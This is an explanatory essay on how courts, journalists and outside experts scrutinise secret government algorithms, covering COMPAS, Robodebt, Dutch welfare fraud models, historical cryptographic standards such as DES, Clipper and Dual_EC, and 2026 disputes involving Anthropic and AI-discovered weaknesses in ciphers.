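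The Houston school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to judge how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated its code as a trade secret. The teachers' expert got limited access during the lawsuit but could not reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that would mean rerunning the analysis and changing everyone else's.

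The judge rejected some of the teachers' claims but let them go to trial on whether the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. He wrote that SAS could keep its trade secrets, and that if secret scores made fair procedures impossible, the solution was to stop the district from using them to dismiss people. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Because of the settlement, the case is a weaker precedent than campaigners sometimes suggest, but the judge's reasoning is sound, since an agency can respect a vendor's secrets by buying a different product.

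Eric Loomis was less successful. A Wisconsin judge referred to his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores without knowing how the company calculated them. The state's supreme court disagreed, noting that he could check the answers and public records that went into his scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it required reports containing such scores to carry warnings, including that the company kept its method secret and that some studies had raised questions about how the tool treated minority defendants. It also ruled that a score could not be the deciding factor in a sentence.

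Checking the inputs is useful, but Loomis needed to know how much each one affected his score. A defendant can confirm that the company counted two previous arrests correctly and still not know whether they raised his score a little or a lot. The warnings are also of limited use to a judge, because they don't indicate how far to discount a particular score.

None of the three courts made the algorithm public. Judges seem more willing to stop a government from using a secret system than to make the government explain it. A government can also avoid a ruling by abandoning the system. In 2020 the British Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, shortly before a court was due to hear a challenge to it.

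### What Anthropic's lawsuit revealed about classified networks

Companies sue governments too, and may have evidence that no citizen could get through a request. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) describes a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of War over limits on the use of the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic said talks had broken down over safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government and ordered all agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

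Anthropic had already said publicly that Claude ran on classified networks and that agencies used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The more useful disclosures in court were about who controlled it there. The government argued in March that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, before or during a military operation if the company thought the military was crossing the company's limits. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's work with governments, replied in a sworn declaration that this was impossible. He said Anthropic had no remote off switch, could not log in to the department's systems or see what military users typed, and could not update the model without approval from the government and the company hosting it.

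Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but a false sworn statement can lead to prosecution, and the department was in a good position to dispute the technical details. If Ramasamy was right, anyone who hoped the company would enforce its own limits should worry, because a vendor that can't see how the military uses its model can't easily notice when the military breaks the agreed terms.

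On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She accepted that the department could choose any vendor, but found that the wider measures were "illegal and baseless" and were unlawful retaliation against the company. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and its claims against some of the agencies. The court record by then included emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, a senior department official. Lin had said in July that the record had "gotten worse for the government".

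The judge also wrote in her ruling that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in "an array of sensitive contexts", which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Press reports, some based on unnamed sources, had already suggested that agencies were using Mythos. A judge's finding is much better evidence, though she didn't name the contexts.

Lin had to decide whether the government had broken the law, not whether Claude analysed intelligence well. Neither side needed to prove how often Claude makes mistakes on a classified network or how those mistakes affect people.

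## Testing systems from outside

Registers and released records mostly contain what officials chose to write down. Error rates are often missing from both, sometimes because nobody in the agency has measured them. An outside audit, a test of a system by people who don't run it, can supply some of those figures. How much the testers can learn depends on their access.

| What testers have | What they can do | What they usually can't learn |
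|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Compare the system's results with what really happened | Why the system made its mistakes |
| The ability to submit test inputs | Change one detail of a case and see whether the result changes | How often the system is wrong about real people |
| A copy of the model with its data | Run thousands of cases and, if the data include the true outcomes, measure errors for each group | Whether staff use the results as the agency says they do |

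### The averaging error in Robodebt

Outcomes alone can be enough to judge a system if people know what the right answer should have been. Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt between 2015 and 2019 to find and recover overpaid benefits. It used simple arithmetic instead of machine learning, but the people who received its letters couldn't see how it had calculated their debts.

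According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked her to explain the difference, and if she couldn't, it demanded money back.

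Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income in those 13 fortnights. The system spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so it counts 13,000 dollars as unreported income from her time on benefits. Under a simplified version of the real rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above 100 dollars a fortnight. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 dollars in total. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the demand to 6,435 dollars, although she owes nothing.

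Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had a similar experience. She worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study, but the department averaged her income over the whole year. Uneven incomes like hers were normal. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for a public inquiry into the scheme, reported in Austaxpolicy that at most a tenth of recipients with earnings had a stable income over a financial year. Among those on youth payments, fewer than 3% did.

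### How recipients found the error

The department began sending about 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By December, people were comparing their letters on social media, and Lyndsey Jackson set up a website, NotMyDebt, to collect their stories. In *Connecting the Dots*, Miller describes how lawyers, journalists and activists joined in, identified possible grounds for complaint and told recipients how to challenge their debts. Miller ran the legal practice at Victoria Legal Aid and counted herself among the participants, so she isn't a neutral witness, but the surge in people seeking help supports her account, with her organisation's legal services rising by 150% in January 2017.

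Journalists looked at the totals. Martin (2017) explained that averaging often produced false debts. He reported in January that the department had sent 232,000 letters in six months and that about 169,000 people had responded online, but after weeks of requests the minister's office still couldn't tell him what proportion of those people had been told they owed money. The department said publicly that 20% of people owed nothing after updating their details, but that this didn't mean their letters were mistakes. The Mandarin's *Losing oxygen to leakers and the media* pointed out that this statement didn't answer the complaint about averaging.

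People discovered the errors in Australia's robo-debt scheme without seeing its software. New Matilda's *Robo-debt And Denial* (2017) reported that lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid had tried to get the algorithm and that officials refused to show them documents about how the programme worked. But recipients had payslips showing what they had earned, and the scheme made the same mistake in case after case. Scattered, unrelated mistakes would have been much harder to expose this way. The stories recipients posted couldn't show how common false debts were, because people with wrong debts had more reason to post.

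### Almost three years to an admission

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, almost three years after the first wave of complaints. According to the inquiry's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging.

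The checks that should have caught the problem failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system's debts were accurate based on the information available. Senior officials had given the Ombudsman a false explanation of the 2014 advice, and ministers then used the report to answer critics. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department corrected those cases and continued with the others.

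Two lawsuits, one of them Amato's, finally led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. In September 2019 he advised that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt. The government later refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled 1.751 billion dollars in debts.

It took much longer to establish who was responsible. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for the Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it didn't have enough admissible evidence.

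Recipients had shown from outside that the Robodebt scheme produced false debts, but only an inquiry with the power to demand documents could show that officials had been warned. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which received more than 958,000 documents, recommended that the government open the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. If the department had published its rule in 2015, an expert could have found the error before the first letter went out.

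### Testing a prediction: COMPAS

Testers can't check a prediction against an existing record such as a payslip. When a court receives a score that rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, nobody yet knows whether the defendant will. Testers have to wait to find out, and then they need records on thousands of people.

In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica collected such records for COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Eric Loomis had challenged in Wisconsin. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Its journalists used a records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial, then used names and dates of birth to find each person's later criminal records. A check of 400 cases suggested that about 4% of the matches were wrong. COMPAS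 scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted anything above 4 as higher risk.

The journalists had at least two years of later records for 7,214 people. The table gives the results for black and white defendants.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
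| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased, mainly because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk.

The developer, Northpointe, pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either race, so a judge could read it the same way for everyone. ProPublica replied that things looked very different to defendants, particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals.

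*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in processing ProPublica's two-year data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected Northpointe's measure, the share of higher-risk ratings that were right, but it barely changed the error rates ProPublica had relied on, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

### Why both kinds of fairness could not hold

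Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were describing consequences of the same arithmetic. Her identity connects four quantities:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.

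The identity follows from counting people. If 1,000 defendants have a base rate of 0.5, 500 of them reoffend. With an FNR of 0.35, the score rates 65% of those 500, or 325 people, as higher risk. With a PPV of 0.6, those 325 are 60% of everyone rated higher risk, so the other 40% is about 217 people who don't reoffend. That is about 43% of the 500 people who don't reoffend, which is the false positive rate.

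If only the base rate changes, to 0.4, the score gives a higher-risk rating to 260 of the 400 people who reoffend and about 173 of the 600 who don't, a false positive rate of about 29%. The score catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a higher-risk rating is equally reliable, but people who don't reoffend are much more likely to be rated higher-risk in the first group.

If two groups have different base rates and the same positive predictive value, they can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, except in extreme cases such as a score that never wrongly rates anyone higher risk. Moving the cut-off or programming the system better doesn't change this unless the predictions become perfect.

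A court can't tell from the identity which measure to use. There is a strong case for caring most about the false positive rate when a wrong higher-risk rating can keep someone in jail before trial. But to equalise that rate between black and white defendants, a court might have to use a different cut-off for each group, which many people would also call unfair. Chouldechova notes that how the score is used matters too. If a high score led to extra help instead of a stricter penalty, the people wrongly rated high would benefit.

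The base rates may also be unreliable. ProPublica had to count new criminal cases, because nobody has a record of every crime. If the police are more likely to arrest a black person than a white person for the same conduct, some of the 12-point difference in the first row comes from policing, and an audit based on the same records can't show how much.

ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite conclusions from the same records because they disagreed about what fairness required. More data would have made the percentages more precise but would not have settled that disagreement. A legislature or a court has to choose which definition of fairness applies, preferably before an agency buys the software.

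### Submitting test inputs

Outcomes show that two groups get different results, but rarely show which details of a case caused the difference. A tester who can submit made-up cases can find out by changing only one detail, such as a claimant's age, and comparing the two scores.

Outsiders can rarely test a government system directly. Submitting a made-up benefit claim could itself be a crime, and offices that score claims don't usually tell claimants their scores. Outsiders can instead rebuild the system and test the copy.

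*Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how its publisher, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, obtained a fraud scorecard that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities had used over two decades. High scores often led to extra checks, including unannounced home visits. The journalists reconstructed the scorecard's calculations, and Lighthouse Reports published them as an interactive web app. They could do this because the scorecard was crude, consisting of a spreadsheet and a short program, whereas nobody could rebuild a large machine learning model from a spreadsheet.

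Made-up cases also have no real outcome to compare the score with. A test can show that a score rises when testers lower the claimant's age, but not whether younger claimants break the rules more often.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

A tester with access to the model itself can run as many cases as she likes. Lighthouse Reports (2023) got this access to a machine learning model that Rotterdam had used since 2017 to help choose which of the city's 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model. It took 315 inputs, including age, language skills and case workers' opinions, and combined 500 decision trees into a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average.

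Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* says that getting the material took nearly two years. Of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam released both the code and the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists found that the city had accidentally included the underlying data, without names, in the web page containing the charts.

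One kind of test compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and non-parents. The other used two copies of the data that were identical except for one characteristic. For instance, every person was a man in one copy and a woman in the other.

The tests can produce very different results. Parents appeared among the high scorers 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. But when the journalists made everyone a parent of one child and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things parents tend to have in common. Both tests are useful because the first shows who bears the burden of investigation and the second helps explain why.

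When the journalists changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to have a high score. Giving everyone poor Dutch instead of good Dutch made a high score 2.22 times as likely. The journalists also combined characteristics and found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to have a high score as a single Dutch man.

These figures don't prove that the model was wrong about anyone. Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations, so the journalists couldn't calculate error rates for different groups. Some of their imaginary people were also unlikely, such as those over 60 with a young child. A model built to detect rule-breaking will give some groups higher scores if they break the rules more often.

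The best evidence against the model came from its training data. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. But the data contained only 52 people under 27, or 0.4% of the total, while that age group made up almost 7% of the city's welfare recipients. A few unusual cases could therefore have shaped how the model scored young people across Rotterdam.

The model's accuracy was also poor. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh. Random checks had found rule violations, deliberate or not, in about 21% of recipients. If the city's figure means 50% more correct selections, about 32 of every 100 people the model picked had broken a rule, and the other 68 would have faced an investigation despite having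 broken none.

In its reply, Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias, said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests, and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It had suspended the model in 2021. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had found by then that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. The city's code included a test for over-represented groups, but staff never ran it.

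### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, and its failure is more informative than Rotterdam's. The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Smart Check used 15 inputs, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, and it was a type of model designed to let people see how each input affects the score. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city said that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could choose applications for investigation better than staff.

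Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published in 2025, tested those claims. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them. The city returned four totals for each group: people rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed and wrongly passed. These totals are enough to calculate every measure in the dispute over COMPAS. The table shows the results for the original model.

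| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice was reasonable, and the city made it openly, which most agencies don't do.

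The city tried to reduce the gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that hadn't deserved investigation. On the test data, the bias against non-Western applicants almost vanished, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

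The city then used the revised model on real applications from June to August 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was also hardly better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 the city said it would abandon the project.

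Lighthouse Reports could explain part of this. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, but the old process flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably too low. The journalists couldn't explain why the bias had reversed. They compared the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. That is too strong, because Chouldechova's result rules out only perfect equality on several measures at once, and a more accurate model can still reduce several gaps together.

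The method relies on trusting the city, which could have invented the totals. The journalists saw no sign that it had, and the results matched the city's internal reports, but the city failed to reproduce some of its earlier figures exactly. Other agencies could still copy the arrangement, because it produces error rates for each group without exposing anyone's file.

Some people would have objected to the system even if its error rates had been fair. The Pulitzer Center reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city on its AI systems, was shocked when he saw the plan to score every applicant. An audit can't resolve an objection to scoring people who have done nothing suspicious, because that objection doesn't depend on how accurate the scores are.

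### When agencies do not cooperate

The systems in Rotterdam and Amsterdam are probably not typical of those that remain hidden. Rotterdam had already suspended its model, and Amsterdam was proud of the care it had taken. An agency with a worse system has more reason to refuse outside scrutiny. France's social security agency, for example, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias.

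Investigators who can't get a model have to rely on other evidence. Amnesty International studied Denmark's welfare fraud systems from May 2022 to April 2024, starting with a year of desk research. It wrote for the Global Investigative Journalism Network that a contractor, citing confidentiality, had refused to give details of its agreements with the Danish authorities.

Internal documents can still reveal a flaw in the method. Lighthouse Reports (2024) investigated Dutch projects that looked for benefit fraud in particular neighbourhoods. One data protection officer had written, "We will find fraud here because we have looked". If investigators search mainly in poor areas, their records will show more fraud there, and a model trained on those records will direct them back to the same areas. The journalists did not test an algorithm, but their months of reporting led the Dutch government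 to say it would stop all such neighbourhood projects.

### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

Agencies often refuse access, saying people would use the information to avoid detection. A Dutch campaign group asked for the criteria behind SyRI, the fraud detection system that a court in The Hague later stopped. AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* quotes the ministry's reply that potential lawbreakers "would know exactly on which stored data they would have to concentrate".

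This is a serious objection to publishing the cut-offs of a system still in use, but it is weak for inputs that people can't change, such as age, and for some that they can. A claimant in Rotterdam who improves her Dutch to lower her score hasn't cheated anyone. If a model flags people for failing to report a new flatmate, those who report one to avoid a flag have done what the law requires.

Agencies can also release a model after they stop using it, as Rotterdam did. This still carries some risk, because agencies reuse their methods. About 70% of the inputs in Rotterdam's 2020–2021 model were also in the 2017–2018 version, so a copy of the old model could have helped someone guess how the new one worked. Rotterdam declined to share details of the replacement it was developing when Lighthouse Reports asked.

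The objection that disclosure helps people cheat hardly applies to test results. Among applicants who need no investigation, one model flags 26% of the Dutch and 44% of the non-Dutch, and knowing this doesn't help anyone cheat. An agency that fears cheating could therefore keep its inputs and cut-offs secret, let outsiders design tests, and publish the error rates. If it also refuses to do this, the risk of cheating probably isn't its main reason for secrecy.

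### Why intelligence systems are harder to test

Welfare systems leave the people they affect with evidence they can compare. Robodebt recipients had letters stating the sum they allegedly owed, and could find strangers online with similar letters. A traveller scored by an intelligence model usually gets no letter. If officers search her bag, she can't tell whether they did so because of a model, a tip or chance, so she has nothing to compare with other people's experience.

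Testers also need to know the right answer. ProPublica could use court records to see who had reoffended, and Amsterdam had people re-examine the applications that its model flagged. An intelligence agency may never learn whether someone it ignored was a spy, and if it does, the answer is probably classified.

The small number of real cases would make testing difficult even with full access. If an agency knows of 20 past attackers and its model would have missed five, the measured false negative rate is 25%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%. ProPublica's data, by contrast, included more than 3,000 people who had reoffended.

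Journalists who study welfare can also try many agencies. Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities and needed only one to agree. Journalists who study intelligence usually have only a few agencies to try in a country, and lawmakers wrote the exemptions in its information law largely with those agencies in mind.

Amsterdam's arrangement could work for some classified systems, because the agency would run the tests and release only totals. But the outsiders would first have to know that the system existed and what kind of people it scored. They would also have to trust figures they couldn't compare with anything else, unless someone with access to the secret records checked them.

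## Secret codes that outsiders could test

People who judge a secret system from outside rarely find out whether they were right. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, provides some exceptions. Since the 1970s the US government has promoted several codes while hiding how parts of them worked or why it chose their designs. Outside experts published their assessments, and much of what the government hid came out years later. The experts were good at proving what a design made possible but much worse at guessing what its designers intended.

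### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, asked for a cipher (a method of scrambling data) that could protect sensitive but unclassified information. IBM proposed one, the NSA helped evaluate it, and a revised version became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The bureau published the whole algorithm, so anyone could program it, but did not publish the reasons behind the design.

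DES scrambles 64 bits of data at a time in 16 rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. In each round, eight tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The tables provide most of the security, because an attacker could undo the other steps with fairly simple algebra. IBM changed its original tables after the NSA became involved, and nobody would explain the new ones. Critics suspected a back door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. In 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford found patterns in the tables that looked deliberate, but couldn't tell what the patterns were for.

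The critics also complained that the key was too short. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Hellman described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, which would try them all in 20 hours. They estimated it would cost 20 million dollars, too much for most criminals but not for an intelligence agency. Officials thought these estimates were far too optimistic.

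A US Senate committee with access to secret material looked into the dispute. It reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the tables, but had not tampered with the design. The critics couldn't check these findings, and the suspicion lasted for more than a decade.

In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in the same few bits, then compares the results. Differences that appear more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key. The attack worked very well against several other ciphers but poorly against DES. Even an improved version needed about 140 trillion chosen blocks of data to break DES. When Biham and Shamir replaced the tables in DES with random ones,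 the cipher became much easier to break.

Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained why in 1994. The IBM team had known about the attack since 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because disclosing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. The critics were right that someone had arranged the tables for a hidden purpose, but the purpose was to make the cipher stronger.

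The critics were right about the key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than 250,000 dollars that found a DES key in 56 hours. According to an internal NSA history that was later declassified, the agency had tried to persuade IBM to accept a 48-bit key, which would have had 1/256 as many possible values as the DES key. So the NSA had wanted a cipher that was easier to break, as the critics suspected, but it had pursued this through a shorter key, which anyone could see, instead of hiding a flaw in the tables.

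### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while letting the police listen if they had legal authority. This arrangement is called key escrow because someone else holds a copy of the key. The cipher inside the chip, Skipjack, was classified.

Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two halves and stored at two agencies. For every call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field contained the chip's serial number, the key for that call encrypted with the chip's permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short code that the receiving chip used to check the field. The police would read the serial number, get both halves of the permanent key and use them to decrypt the key for the call. If a caller removed or altered the field, the check was supposed to fail and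 stop the receiving chip from decrypting the call.

Since the public couldn't see Skipjack, the government invited five outside experts to review it. One of them, Walter Tuchman, had led IBM's work on DES. The experts had weeks instead of years, so they relied heavily on the NSA's own evaluation and added some tests. In July 1993 they reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking Skipjack. They also estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what it then cost to try every DES key. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, 24 more than DES's. Each extra bit doubles the work, and the panel assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months.

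The reviewers acknowledged that the safety of a call depended on the whole system, but they left the rest of the system for a later report. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the part they hadn't yet covered. He had a prototype card that used the same escrow system, and he didn't need to know how Skipjack worked to find the flaw.

A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a field made of random bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze could feed random fields to his own card until it accepted one, which would take about 42 minutes on average, and then send that field with his message. The recipient's chip would accept it and decrypt the message normally. Police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key, so the user would have the government's strong encryption without giving the government access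 to the message.

Officials replied that the trick was too slow for ordinary phone calls. That was fair, but someone sending a file could easily wait 42 minutes. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway, largely because they didn't want the government to hold their keys.

The panel's verdict on the cipher itself held up. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov found an attack that worked on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but not on the full cipher. The attack showed that the safety margin was thinner than the panel's report had suggested.

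### Dual_EC

The third design, Dual_EC, generated random numbers, which computers need to make secret keys. An attacker who can predict these numbers can work out the keys without breaking any cipher. NIST published Dual_EC in 2006 as one of four approved generators. The NSA had promoted it, although it was far slower than the others.

A generator of this kind keeps a hidden number. At each step it uses that number to produce some output and then replaces it with a new one. The method is safe only if nobody can work out the hidden number from the output. Dual_EC calculated both the output and the new hidden number using a pair of constants printed in the standard, and NIST didn't explain where the constants came from.

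In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that a secret third number could link the two constants. Somebody who picked that number first could easily calculate a matching pair of constants from it, but nobody could feasibly recover it from the constants alone. Whoever made the published constants may have kept such a number.

Anyone with the secret number could take a little output from the generator, calculate its next internal number, and predict everything it produced afterwards. Dual_EC left 16 bits out of each output, so the attacker would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Shumow and Ferguson demonstrated the attack with constants they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door, because they couldn't tell whether anyone had kept the secret number for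 the official constants.

NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard for six more years. In September 2013 The New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC and withdrew it in 2014. No public document contains the secret number, so the evidence that the NSA had it is strong but indirect.

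The delay mattered because companies were using the generator. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2015 Juniper Networks discovered that an intruder had changed the code of its firewalls. Researchers found that the change replaced one of the Dual_EC constants, which in effect gave the intruder control of the back door. Shumow and Ferguson had been right in 2007, but nobody could make NIST answer them.

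### Where outside judgement worked

| Subject of the verdict | What the experts could examine | Verdict | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES key | Its length and the price of chips | Too short | A private group found a key in 56 hours |
| DES tables | The tables, without the reasons for them | Possible back door | The tables protected against a secret attack |
| Clipper's cipher | The cipher, shown only to five invited experts | Strong | No shortcut against the full cipher after publication |
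| Clipper's escrow system | A working card | Users could evade it | Blaze's method worked on the card |
| Dual_EC | The algorithm, without the origin of its constants | Its designer could hold a key | Leaked memos supported the suspicion |

The experts did best when they had something to test. Diffie and Hellman needed only arithmetic and hardware prices, Blaze needed an encryption card, and Shumow and Ferguson needed the published algorithm. Other people could repeat their work, so nobody had to take their findings on trust. Running the cipher could not settle the suspicion about the DES tables, because it concerned the designers' motives.

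Published reasons would have helped with both DES and Dual_EC, but IBM couldn't explain its DES tables without revealing a powerful attack. The designers of Dual_EC could have explained their constants with little risk by deriving them from a public source, such as the digits of pi, using a method cryptographers already knew that left no room for a secret number. A refusal to explain is much more suspicious when explaining carries so little risk, and a citizen can apply the same test to an agency that won't say which kinds of data its fraud model uses.

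The number of critics mattered too. Five capable people reviewed Skipjack in a few weeks. They started with the cipher and did not find the flaw that Blaze found. NIST learned from this history when it replaced DES, and held an open competition from 1997 to 2000. Fifteen teams published their designs, explained their choices, and tried to break one another's designs. The winning design, by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and the NSA later approved it for classified information.

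These histories probably overstate how well outsiders find back doors, because the table can't include one that nobody has found. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970 and sold rigged cipher machines to foreign governments for decades. Some customers had suspicions, but the ownership didn't become public until 2020.

### AI findings that outsiders can't test

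In 2026 AI companies began using their models to look for weaknesses in ciphers, and at first they published what they found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, and another on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the keys within hours. The AES result was subtler, and even with a computer-checked proof, human experts would have to confirm that the theorem meant what readers thought it meant.

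Anthropic published further results on 30 November, about lattices, the mathematics behind the main new codes designed to resist quantum computers. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack mattered little in practice unless you had a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Outside cryptographers had the papers and agreed within days that the results did not threaten any code in use.

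Other findings stayed secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant codes. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected codes. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

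Outsiders had no attack to test, so they studied the wording of the government's advice. The NSA had told operators to look for certain codes, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Elliptic curves are the mathematics behind much of the encryption between browsers and websites. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA had flagged the very common 256-bit curves, such as P-256, but not RSA, an older code. He inferred that somebody had probably broken or seriously weakened the 256-bit curves, and that the attack ran on ordinary computers.

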